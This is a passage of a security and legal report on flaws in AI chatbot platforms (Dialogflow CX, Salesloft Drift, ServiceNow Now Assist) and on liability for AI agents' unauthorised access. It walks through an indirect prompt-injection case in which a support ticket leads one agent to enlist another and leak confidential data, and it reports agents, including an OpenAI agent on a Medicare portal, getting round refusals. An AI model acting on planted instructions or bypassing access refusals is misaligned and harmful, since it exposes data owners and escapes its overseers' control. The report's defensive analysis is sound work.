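eWeek's *Google Dialogflow CX Flaw Shows AI Chatbots Need Stronger Access Controls* (2026) found no separate security notice from Google and no CVE number, the identifier that a flaw gets in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The release notes for Dialogflow have no entry for it either, though they record other security fixes. eWeek concluded that the details of the method rest on Varonis alone. Other coverage, such as SecurityWeek's *Google Dialogflow CX Bug Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Conversations*, repeats Varonis' description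 and adds no test of its own. Google's statement does confirm that there was a flaw to fix, and Google has not publicly disputed the description.

### Other flaws in the same product

Google patched a separate flaw on 15 March 2026 that is easy to confuse with this one because it also involved playbooks. According to *CVE-2026-4764 Detail* (2026), in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the software failed to check users' authority when they imported a playbook, so a user with certain roles could import a malicious one and potentially take over the whole project. Google rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity. It could have been worse than the one Varonis found, since a project may also hold databases and other services.

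Another flaw concerned webhooks, which let a chatbot send requests to other services. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-12952 Detail* (2025), a developer who could edit a chatbot's webhooks could make them use the access token of Dialogflow's own service account. This extended the developer's access from one chatbot to resources across the project. Google rated the flaw's severity 8.7 out of 10 and fixed it in February 2025, before introducing Code Blocks.

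The service account was a confused deputy, meaning that others could misuse its permissions, and the problem did not stay fixed for long. In June 2025 the security company Tenable reported that developers could act as the same service account through a chatbot's tools. *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Dialogflow Service Agent Token Leak and Abuse* describes an attacker choosing a different type of token to start programs in the project without having permission to run them. Google marked this as fixed in October. Tenable's notice calls the flaw "critical" in its summary but lists the risk as "low".

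Like the flaw Varonis found, all three required some kind of developer access. An outsider could have used a fourth flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-13427* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 6.9 out of 10. Where a company restricted its chatbot to people who had logged in, a stranger could get around the restriction by changing the requests that the chat window sent. The stranger could then talk to the chatbot, draw on its knowledge and trigger its functions. An AI agent could have done this as easily as a person, but it would not have gained control of the chatbot. Google fixed the flaw in versions released after 20 August 2025.

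### Four kinds of isolation between chatbots

"Isolated" can mean several things when two chatbots share a platform. The table lists four meanings and shows how each applied to Dialogflow CX before Google fixed the flaw.

| What the platform isolates | What this should prevent | Dialogflow CX before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | A developer of one chatbot edits another. | A company could limit a developer's role to one chatbot. |
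| Running code | One chatbot's code reads or changes what another is using. | Chatbots with Code Blocks shared an environment within each project, and their code could change it. |
| Networks | A chatbot's code sends data to an outside address. | Code Blocks could connect to any address, even from a chatbot inside a perimeter. |
| Credentials | A chatbot's code uses an account with powers it should not have. | Code Blocks could obtain tokens for a Google service account with few privileges. |

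The insurer's settings were isolated throughout the imagined attack. The freelancer's account could not edit the claims chatbot, and a review of permissions would have shown no problem. But anyone who can edit a chatbot with Code Blocks can also run code, and the freelancer's code ran in the same place as the claims chatbot's, where the limit on the freelancer's role did not apply.

Google describes the project as the unit that isolates resources, so the insurer arguably should have expected this. Putting the chatbots in separate projects would have kept them apart. But Google also offers roles limited to one chatbot, which a customer could reasonably take to mean that a developer of one chatbot has no power over the others. The insurer also had no way to see that the environment was shared.

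If Google had separated only the running code, the attacker could still have read the conversations of the opening-hours chatbot and sent them to an outside server. But the claims chatbot, which matters most in this example, would have been safe.

Blocking outside connections alone would have done less, because the altered file could still have made the claims chatbot say what an attacker wanted. Extracting the answers would have been harder, though perhaps not impossible, because data can leave by other routes. Varonis, for example, extracted the service account's tokens without an outside connection by displaying them in an error message on Dialogflow's settings page.

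Credentials need to be secured separately because an attacker with a powerful token may not need to break into another chatbot's environment. With the webhook flaw, a developer of one chatbot gained power across the project without altering a shared file. But giving the insurer's two chatbots separate credentials would not have protected the policyholders' conversations, because these passed through the shared environment in readable form.

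## Chatbot connections to other systems at Salesloft Drift and ServiceNow

The access tokens that Varonis extracted from Dialogflow CX belonged to an account with few privileges. In August 2025, attackers stole much more useful tokens from Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors and potential buyers. With these, they could access many companies' customer records at once without talking to any chatbot.

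### What a stored token allows

A chatbot that looks up customers' records, or files a visitor's question as a support case, needs a way into the system that holds them. At many companies that system is Salesforce, an online service in which sales and support staff keep contact details, deals and correspondence with customers. The usual way to connect the two is OAuth, a standard for issuing and using access tokens. It works roughly like this:

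1. An administrator at the deploying company logs in to Salesforce and approves access for the chatbot platform.
2. Salesforce issues an access token to the platform, which stores it.
3. The platform sends the token with each request, for example when it needs a customer's open support cases.
4. Salesforce checks that the token is valid and covers the request, then returns the records.

Access tokens often expire within hours, so the platform usually also gets a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without involving the administrator again. This can keep the connection working for years after everyone at the company has forgotten about it.

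The administrator's password and second login factor matter only at the first step. After that, the token works for whoever holds it, unless the company has restricted its use, for example to a list of permitted network addresses. A thief who copies the token can start at step 3 and send requests straight to Salesforce. The chatbot's system prompt, guardrails and refusals can't stop this, because no message passes through the model. The thief can also export thousands of records in one request, which would take a very long time in a chat window.

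Such a theft is hard to notice because requests from an approved connection look like normal automation and set off no login alarms, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths Tied to a Year of ShinyHunters* (2026), which reports on Microsoft's study of a year of attacks on Salesforce customers. The warning signs are in what the connection does, such as a sudden large export, but most companies' Salesforce logging was not designed to show this.

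### How the attackers reached Drift's tokens

Drift belongs to Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Salesloft hired the investigation firm Mandiant, which Google owns, and published Mandiant's findings in its *Trust Center*. Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where it kept program code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated jobs. They then got into Drift's part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud service, and took the OAuth tokens for Drift customers' connections.

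In September, CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account, and Mandiant's final summary does not explain it either. According to the summary, the attackers searched GitHub for secrets and took some from environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs and that often include passwords. Salesloft later replaced secrets it had found in its code. An AWS credential among them would explain how the attackers got from GitHub to AWS, but Salesloft has not confirmed this.

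*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google's threat intelligence team, reports that the attackers used the tokens to query companies' Salesforce records from 8 August until at least 18 August. The attackers counted the customer accounts, sales deals, users and support cases, then exported large volumes of data.

Google believes the attackers mainly wanted more credentials. They searched the exported records for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases can contain these credentials because customers sometimes paste a key or a log file into a request for help. The attackers deleted their export jobs afterwards, but this did not erase the logs.

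On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Salesloft at first said, wrongly, that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google announced that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the platform as potentially compromised.

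Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which are fixed credentials issued by those services. These customers had to revoke the keys themselves, service by service. Salesloft then took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September without some of its connections.

Mandiant's summary dates the whole intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, so the attackers may have kept some access to Drift's systems for two weeks after Salesloft revoked the Salesforce tokens. The summary does not describe what they did in those two weeks.

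### Three minutes at Cloudflare

Cloudflare (2025), a company that protects and speeds up websites, published a detailed timeline of the theft from its own records. It had used Drift to let website visitors contact it, and it kept its customer support cases in Salesforce.

On 9 August, before they had opened any of Cloudflare's own support records, the attackers tried an API token that Cloudflare had issued to one of its customers. The token was no longer valid. Cloudflare does not know where the attackers got it, but suggests that it may have come from another Drift customer whose support records they had already copied.

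The attackers logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August with the stolen Drift credential. Over the next few days, they looked at what kinds of records the account held, how the support team handled cases and how many requests Salesforce would accept. On 17 August they exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, and deleted the export job less than half a minute later.

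Cloudflare heard about the breach on 23 August, six days after the export and three days after Salesloft revoked the tokens. It searched the stolen text, found 104 Cloudflare API tokens and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them. On 2 September, it notified the customers whose data the attackers had taken.

A fairly simple restriction on where Drift's token could be used might have prevented this. Salesloft told the makers of connected software that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of network addresses. The attackers logged in to Cloudflare's account from rented servers that were not on the list, so those logins would have failed if Salesforce had accepted Drift's token only from listed addresses. The attackers might then have tried to send their requests through Drift's own cloud servers, which they had already accessed, but this would have been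 harder and perhaps easier to notice.

Cloudflare also recommends least privilege, which means giving each connection only the access it needs. A chatbot that passes on visitors' questions has little need to export every old support case. A token with narrower access would have limited what the thieves could take.

### How one supplier connected unrelated companies

The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the thefts might have affected, and that 22 companies had publicly confirmed by early September that they were victims. The larger figure includes possible victims, and many companies say nothing in public unless they have to. Cloudflare's estimate was "hundreds". The companies named in the reports include the security vendors Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks and Proofpoint.

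Most of these organisations were connected only through their supplier. Suppose a hotel chain and a maker of dental equipment both use Drift. Neither can see the other's records in Salesforce, and a token for one company's records does not give access to the other's. This tenant isolation within Salesforce did not fail, and Google found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. But Drift held tokens for both companies, so anyone who got into its token store could reach both companies' records.

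The breach then spread to people who had never used Drift. If the hotel chain had once pasted a password into a support request to Cloudflare, the attackers would have got it with Cloudflare's records, whether or not the hotel chain had a chatbot. Revoking Drift's tokens would not have changed that password.

The food delivery company Grubhub seems to have suffered this delayed damage. IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026) reports that Grubhub confirmed a data breach and extortion demands in January 2026, and that the news site BleepingComputer found the attackers were using data from the Drift thefts. Cory Michal of the security company AppOmni told IT Brew that stolen keys and tokens stay valid until each customer replaces them.

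The security company Sophos (2025) was less exposed. It used Drift but had not connected it directly to Salesforce, which it said significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data. It still replaced every secret related to Drift and asked its suppliers that were connected to Drift whether the breach had affected them.

A company that removed its chatbot after the Drift breach could still have lost the same kind of data through another product connected to its systems. Klue, a supplier of market intelligence, also holds tokens for its customers' sales systems. In June 2026, attackers got into Klue with an old credential from an abandoned prototype, according to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026). They added code that collected the tokens, then used the tokens to copy data from customers' systems. The security company Huntress, the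 first customer to confirm that it was affected, lost business contacts and price quotes.

None of these accounts mentions an AI agent among the attackers. Ordinary scripts were enough for the exports, and one tool used the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", which suggests that it was written to collect data from many companies. An AI agent might have been more useful for searching the stolen support cases, since customers may describe login details in ordinary sentences that a simple search would miss.

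Salesloft announced on 6 March 2026, according to 1mind (2026), that it would gradually retire Drift and refer its customers to 1mind, which makes AI sales assistants. Salesloft presented this as a product decision and did not mention the breach. By then, Salesforce had restored its connections to Salesloft's other products but not to Drift. A company that switches to a new chatbot usually has to approve new tokens. It also needs to revoke the old ones, because removing a chat window from a website doesn't do so.

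### Weak proof of identity at ServiceNow

A flaw in ServiceNow's software could have let an attacker act as a company's administrator without stealing the administrator's credentials. Companies use ServiceNow to handle IT support and other requests. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, can reset passwords or file support tickets. Employees can message it through other programs, such as Slack or Microsoft Teams. ServiceNow had recently extended these connections so that outside AI agents could communicate with its own AI agents, a product called Now Assist.

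When such a message arrives, ServiceNow must check which outside service sent it and which user it was sent for. In October 2025, Aaron Costello, then a researcher at AppOmni, found that both checks were weak in the new connections for AI agents.

The outside service proved its identity with a secret, but ServiceNow had given every customer the same secret, which never changed. Anyone who learned it from one customer's system could use it to contact the chatbot of any other customer where the connections were active. The secret alone gave the caller no special permissions, since the chatbot still treated them as an unidentified user.

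The second check, which linked the caller to a user's account, was even weaker. It required only the user's email address, without a password or a second login factor. A caller who had the shared secret and knew an administrator's email address could use the chatbot as that administrator. As in Meta's account recovery, the software acted on requests without verifying who made them.

Costello thought impersonating a user was a fairly small risk on its own, because the chatbot's replies went to a preset address that the attacker could not read. The flaw became critical because the same connection could start ServiceNow's AI agents, which then acted with the impersonated user's permissions. One example agent that came with the product could create records of any type. In Costello's test, it created a new account with full administrator rights, and he was then able to log in.

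The agent only had to be active to be exploited, so companies that had never offered it to users in a chat might have wrongly thought they were safe. The agent also asked the supposed administrator in the chat to approve each change before making it. Costello could not see the request but approved the change anyway.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the official record of the flaw, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and a week later ServiceNow had fixed most of the systems it runs for customers. It also provided updates for customers who run the software themselves. ServiceNow changed the shared secret and removed the powerful example agent. The flaw became public in January 2026.

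Nobody has reported an attack that used the ServiceNow flaw. ServiceNow had no evidence of any before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation in January. This doesn't rule out an attack, because an impostor's requests would have run under a real user's name and might have looked like that user's own work.

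AppOmni, which sells a product that protects ServiceNow's AI agents, calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but gives no measure for the comparison. The faults, a shared password and an email address accepted as proof of identity, would have been familiar to a security tester twenty years ago. The AI agents made them more damaging, because a messaging flaw that Costello considered minor now gave access to almost everything in the system.

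Costello also warns that a company's own connections may have the same faults, which ServiceNow's update would not fix. He recommends requiring a second login factor before linking an outside user to an account. That would have stopped the impersonation even if an attacker had the secret.

### Agents that enlist other agents

In November 2025, AppOmni published another of Costello's findings about Now Assist. An attacker with a genuine account but few rights writes malicious instructions into a support ticket, which an AI agent later reads for a user with more rights. This is indirect prompt injection, but the agent that reads the ticket needs no dangerous tools of its own because it can pass tasks to other agents.

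Three default settings made this possible:

- The language models available for Now Assist supported agent discovery, a feature that lets an agent find others to complete a task.
- Agents that a company made available through the same chat automatically joined the same team.
- Each agent became discoverable, meaning that others on its team could find it, as soon as the company published it.

A company could therefore publish two agents for unrelated jobs without realising that they could call each other. One component assigns tasks and another searches the team for a suitable agent.

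Costello tested this with two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, which he made available only to an administrator. One read support tickets and sorted them into categories, and the other could read, create and change records. He then created a user account that could file tickets but not read other people's. He used it to file a ticket containing instructions for any agent that read it to copy the text of a confidential ticket into the new ticket, and to find another agent to do this if it could not.

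When the administrator asked the first agent to categorise the ticket, it enlisted the second, which copied the confidential text into the user's own ticket, where the user could read it. The agents were confused deputies because they used the administrator's permissions, not those of the person who wrote the instructions. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to email records out and to give a user administrator rights.

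ServiceNow told Costello that agent discovery was behaving as intended, and updated its documentation to explain the settings better. Costello agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default options. They seem to differ over whether those defaults are sensible. The feature is meant to let agents help each other, and a company that wants this would find it annoying to connect each pair by hand. But an administrator who doesn't know that the agents can find each other can't judge the risk.

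The default settings alone may not have allowed the attack. According to AppOmni, it succeeds only when the agents' tools can run without approval. AppOmni does not state whether that was the default for every tool in the test. In the flaw disclosed in January, the example agent's tool for creating records did require approval. The number of companies exposed therefore depends on how they had set up their tools, which nobody has measured.

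AppOmni recommends requiring approval for any tool that can change records or send email, and putting agents with different jobs in separate teams. If the categorising agent had been in its own team, it would still have read the hostile instructions but would have found no other agent to carry them out. ServiceNow has since withdrawn the ready-made agent that could change records, though companies can build their own with the same powers.

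### How far each attack could spread

| | Salesloft Drift | ServiceNow's identity flaw | ServiceNow's agent discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A real theft, confirmed by the supplier, Google and victims | A test by AppOmni of a flaw that ServiceNow fixed | A test by AppOmni of settings that ServiceNow considers intended |
| What the attacker needed | Access to the supplier's stored tokens | The shared secret and a user's email address | An account that could file a ticket |
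| Whose powers the attacker used | Those of the chatbot's connection | Those of the impersonated user | Those of the user whose agent read the ticket |
| Possible spread | From one supplier to many companies, and on to their customers | Through one company's ServiceNow system | Between agents on one team |

The Drift breach is the only one of the three known to have harmed anyone. Salesloft and Google could trace it in the logs and count the affected companies, at least roughly. AppOmni used a test system to show what an attacker could do in ServiceNow, and the harm to a real company would depend on its agents and data.

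Companies also have to respond differently to stolen tokens and false identities. Revoking a stolen token ends its use immediately but does not recover data already copied. Changing ServiceNow's shared secret shut out anyone who knew only the old one, but as long as an email address was enough to identify a user, anyone who learned the new secret could have impersonated someone.

Asking a person for approval helps in only one of the three cases. An administrator asked to let an agent copy a confidential ticket into a stranger's ticket has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong. In the identity flaw, the approval request went to the impostor, and the Drift thieves sent their requests to Salesforce without using an agent that could have asked for approval.

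Separate teams of agents would not have protected Drift's customers either, because the attack started outside their systems. They could protect themselves only by restricting the token or by not connecting Drift to their records.

Each attack using the identity flaw would have reached only one company's system. But every company had the same secret and email addresses are easy to find, so an attacker could have repeated the attack at other companies that had the connections switched on. CISA's entry lists the flaw as one that attackers could automate. An AI agent or a simple script could have worked through a list of companies, using one administrator's email address for each.

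## When an AI agent's use of a chatbot is unlawful, and who answers for it

Hacking laws apply to people and companies, and usually depend on what they intended or knew. The people who used stolen Drift tokens to export companies' records must have known they had no right to do so. An AI agent that talks to a shop's chatbot is harder to judge, because it may have a customer's permission but not the shop's, and it may take a step that no person chose.

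### "Without authorization" in US law

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its broadest provision makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. The act covers practically any computer connected to the internet, and victims can sue if the intrusion cost them at least $5,000. It does not define "without authorization", so courts have had to decide what the phrase means.

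In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Supreme Court ruled that he had not broken the CFAA, because a person exceeds authorised access only by entering a part of a computer that is off limits to them, such as a particular file or database. Using permitted access for a bad reason is not enough. The court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. In a footnote, it left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or a contract or policy can also close one.

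The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, applied this to public websites in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ collected data from public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn had ordered it to stop. The court thought the CFAA probably did not apply, since a page that anyone can open in a browser has no gate. The ruling was preliminary, and hiQ later lost on other grounds when a lower court found it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

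Pages behind a login are different because a website can shut out another company even if users have given that company their passwords. The Ninth Circuit held this in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). A company that continues after a formal demand to stop is accessing the site without authorisation.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

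An AI agent that shops from a customer's account resembles Power Ventures, because the customer agrees to the access and the website objects. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, which runs on the user's computer and has an optional Assistant that can shop on Amazon. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, Perplexity chose not to send Amazon a label that would have identified the Assistant and let Amazon block it.

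Amazon sued in November 2025, after a formal demand and technical blocks had failed. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026). She found that Amazon was likely to win under both the CFAA and a similar California law.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the order in *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. Only the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicated with Amazon's servers, so it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The Assistant could not itself access Amazon in the legal sense because it is "a tool, not a person", according to the opinion as quoted in McCarthy's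 *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals, and courts are supposed to read unclear criminal laws in favour of the accused.

The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims on the evidence so far, and the judges wrote that they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. The decision depended heavily on where the software ran. It would be much less helpful to an agent that runs entirely on its maker's servers and messages a shop's chatbot from there. Wilson Sonsini advises makers of AI agents to avoid direct connections between their own servers and other companies' websites.

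Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners must be able to set the terms on which AI agents enter their systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September. Amazon then filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that a judge had dismissed parts of the new complaint but allowed the claims about iPhones and iPads to proceed. If the Assistant on those devices reaches Amazon through Perplexity's servers, the reasoning in the court's August decision may not protect it.

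### Four visits to a shop's chatbot

If a customer's AI agent logs in with her permission and asks the shop's chatbot where her parcel is, this is very unlikely to break the CFAA. She is entitled to see her own order, and after the Amazon ruling she is probably the one accessing the shop's computer, at least if the agent runs in her browser. A shop whose terms forbid agents can block the agent, close her account or perhaps sue for breach of contract. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms for users. Amazon did this in September when it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and told customers that its conditions of use did not allow unauthorised agents. It is less clear whether a customer commits a crime if she gets round a block after the shop has personally banned her. *Power Ventures* suggests that she might, but that case concerned a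 company with its own servers.

In the second example, an agent uses a public chatbot to write code, as ChipotlAI Max reportedly did with Chipotle's. The chatbot's terms allow only questions about orders. *hiQ* suggests that this is not hacking, because anyone can use the chat without logging in, but *Van Buren*'s footnote leaves room for another court to decide that written terms can make access unauthorised. The shop could still claim for breach of contract, but it would have to show that the user had accepted the terms, and a link at the bottom of the page may not be enough.

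The law is least settled when an agent persuades a chatbot to show it another person's data. The shop would argue that other customers' orders are off limits, so obtaining them exceeds authorised access. The user would reply that the shop's own software gave the orders to anyone who asked, without requiring a password. If the only safeguard was a sentence in the system prompt, a court would have to decide whether that sentence counts as an access control or only as a policy addressed to the model.

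In the nearest precedent, two men collected about 114,000 email addresses from AT&T's website in 2010 by sending it one iPad serial number after another. One of them, Andrew Auernheimer, was convicted under the CFAA, but an appeals court overturned his conviction in 2014 because the trial had taken place in the wrong state, without deciding whether the access was authorised. The user's intention would also matter. Someone who told the agent to get a stranger's address is in a much worse position than someone whose agent mistyped an order number.

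The fourth agent finds a password that a developer published by mistake and logs in with it. If a person told it to, this is a clear violation, because a password is the standard example of a gate and finding one does not give permission to use it. The violation is less clear if the user only wanted a refund for a late parcel and the agent found and used the password by itself, because the user did not intend the unauthorised access.

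### Knowledge and intent in the UK

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is more explicit about the state of mind it requires. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function if three things are true:

- The person intends to get access to a program or data.
- That access is unauthorised.
- The person knows, when causing the computer to perform the function, that it is unauthorised.

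The offence does not require obtaining information or causing loss, so a failed login attempt can be enough. In this respect the act is broader than the CFAA provision. But carelessness is not enough for section 1, and recklessness counts only for other offences in the act, such as impairing a computer.

The third condition depends on when the customer has guilty knowledge. A customer who starts an agent with an innocent goal has none at that moment, even if the agent later uses a stolen password. If she sees the agent doing this and tells it to continue, she probably then has guilty knowledge.

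British law may be stricter about the third example. In a 1999 case about an American Express employee who looked up accounts that were not part of her work, the House of Lords held that permission to see some data does not extend to other data of the same kind. A person who knowingly gets a chatbot to reveal a stranger's order could hardly claim the shop's consent, because the act requires consent from someone entitled to control access. A chatbot is not a person and so cannot give that consent, although its owner might have authorised it to decide who sees what.

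### An intrusion that nobody intended

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using its models to look up public spending on medicines. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent first visited the portal for ordinary statistics, was refused some information, and then found a way around the refusal. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles said the agent had chosen to "scale the fence".

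OpenAI said that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records. Marles called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI discovered the intrusion in a review it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that prime minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company did not notify the government until 10 September, and said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI later admitted that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

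OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". If true, this is close to a defence, because Australia's Criminal Code, like section 1 of the British act, requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. OpenAI's staff intended the agent to visit websites, but nothing published so far shows that anyone there knew it was getting past a block.

A person who received those refusals would have had trouble denying that they knew. The agent received them, but it is not a person, and the law normally attributes knowledge to a company through its directors and employees. A court could treat the agent as one of the company's means of acting and count what it processed as the company's knowledge. This would be a considerable change, because it would make a company criminally liable on the basis of facts no human in it had noticed.

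During training, an OpenAI agent used another company's chatbot without permission. Perplexity's argument would not help OpenAI much in this case, because OpenAI was both the agent's developer and its user, so there was no outside customer to whom a court could attribute the access. The obstacle to holding OpenAI liable is showing that it intended the access.

This defence becomes weaker with each incident. Once a developer knows that its agents sometimes get round refusals, running them again with the same freedom looks reckless. Recklessness still would not meet the test in section 1, but it would help a victim who sued for negligence. A government that wants to punish such conduct would probably need an offence based on recklessness or a duty to control agents, rather than a broader reading of intent.

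### What a company owes for its chatbot's words

A company whose chatbot is attacked may still owe something to its customers. The best-known case on chatbots' statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. It told him he could book at full price and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

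Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's information. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It said Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its information was accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on that information. He received about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

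The decision does not bind other courts, and nobody showed what kind of software the chatbot used. But the decision applies ordinary legal principles, and its reasoning would probably persuade judges elsewhere.

It does not cover a person who manipulates a chatbot into making a promise, because that person has not reasonably relied on that promise. Chris Bakke, who got the Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to offer him a new car for one dollar, knew that the dealer had not decided to sell at that price. Contract law leads to the same result, since a buyer generally can't hold a seller to an offer the buyer knows is a mistake.

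The result changes if someone other than the customer manipulated the chatbot. Suppose a planted review makes a shop's chatbot tell a customer that a kettle comes with a ten-year guarantee. The customer relies on this just as reasonably as Moffatt did. The shop could reply that it was deceived too, and the outcome would then depend on whether it had taken reasonable care, for example by keeping reviews out of the documents the chatbot uses.

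When an AI agent does the bargaining, it is unclear whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades that two programs made at about 250 times the market price. It looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program and up to the time of the trades, and upheld the trades. Those programs followed fixed rules, whereas a customer who tells an AI agent to "get the best price" can't predict that it will invent a trade rule, so she may sincerely believe the bargain is honest. A court could still refuse to let her keep a benefit that her agent obtained by deception, which seems fairer.

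### Duties after a leak of personal data

Data protection law gives less weight to intent. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach includes accidental disclosure to the wrong person. If a customer's AI agent mistypes an order number and the shop's chatbot gives it a stranger's address, the shop has had a breach, even though nobody attacked it.

The shop must then report the breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the people affected is high, the shop must tell them too. A supplier that runs the chatbot must tell the shop about a breach without undue delay. The UK has kept nearly the same rules. In the US, the duties come mostly from state laws and often apply only to certain kinds of data, such as bank details or login credentials. Meta filed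 its notices to Maine and Nebraska about the stolen Instagram accounts under such laws.

The Medicare case illustrates a gap in these rules. They generally require the organisation that held the data to report, but that organisation may not know that anything happened. The agent's developer may be the only one that does, and it has no obvious duty under these rules to tell the organisation about the intrusion.

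A breach does not automatically make the shop liable. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate. But the organisation has to prove its security was appropriate, and a shop whose order lookup never checked who was asking would have trouble doing so.

### Who should bear the loss

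The argument for holding an agent's developer responsible is that the developer can do the most to prevent harm. It can test the agent, restrict its tools and see how it behaves for thousands of users, while each user sees only their own task. It also profits from selling an agent that doesn't give up easily. The argument against is that an agent is a general tool, and its developer can't foresee every use. The Ninth Circuit shared some of this concern and thought an injunction against Perplexity would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

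A developer that stays in control of its agent has a weaker claim that it only made a tool. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman writes that courts will now look closely at what such companies do to help their users. At some undefined point, the company itself is accessing the website. He expects inconsistent rulings and high legal costs.

Others would first hold the person who uses the agent responsible. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* cites the principle that people are liable for what their agents do on their behalf. The user chose the goal and gets the benefit. The article also cites a ruling in Ryanair's lawsuit against Booking that a party who directs or induces someone else's unauthorised access may be liable for it.

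This works well for a user who told the agent to cheat, but it is less convincing for one who asked for a legitimate refund. The principle was made for human agents, who can understand instructions and answer for their own wrongs, whereas the Ninth Circuit treated the Assistant as a tool. A person who uses a tool is normally liable for harm she intends or carelessly causes. It is hard to call a customer careless for using a popular product as its maker recommends, and she is also the party least able to pay.

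It is reasonable to treat the company that deployed the chatbot as partly responsible when customer data leaks. The company chose to connect the chatbot to its customers' records, and it can often prevent the harm with an inexpensive server-side check of whose order is being looked up, which works against any developer's agent. The affected customers usually have a relationship only with the company, and they may never find out which agent or developer was involved. The company also has a duty to protect the data it holds for them, even if whoever took it was also at fault.

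These responsibilities can coexist. It is probably fairest for the shop to compensate its customers if it left out a basic check, and then recover what it can from whoever caused the intrusion. That would be the user if the user intended it, and the developer if the agent broke in without being asked to. The shop would first need to identify the agent, and might have only a network address to identify it by if the agent ran in an anonymous visitor's browser.

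## What security guidance says about isolating chatbots

A company whose chatbot has leaked customers' data may have to show that its security was appropriate. Security agencies and industry groups have started to describe what appropriate security involves for systems built on language models. Most of them assume that attackers will sometimes succeed in manipulating the model, so they focus on limiting what it can do when that happens.

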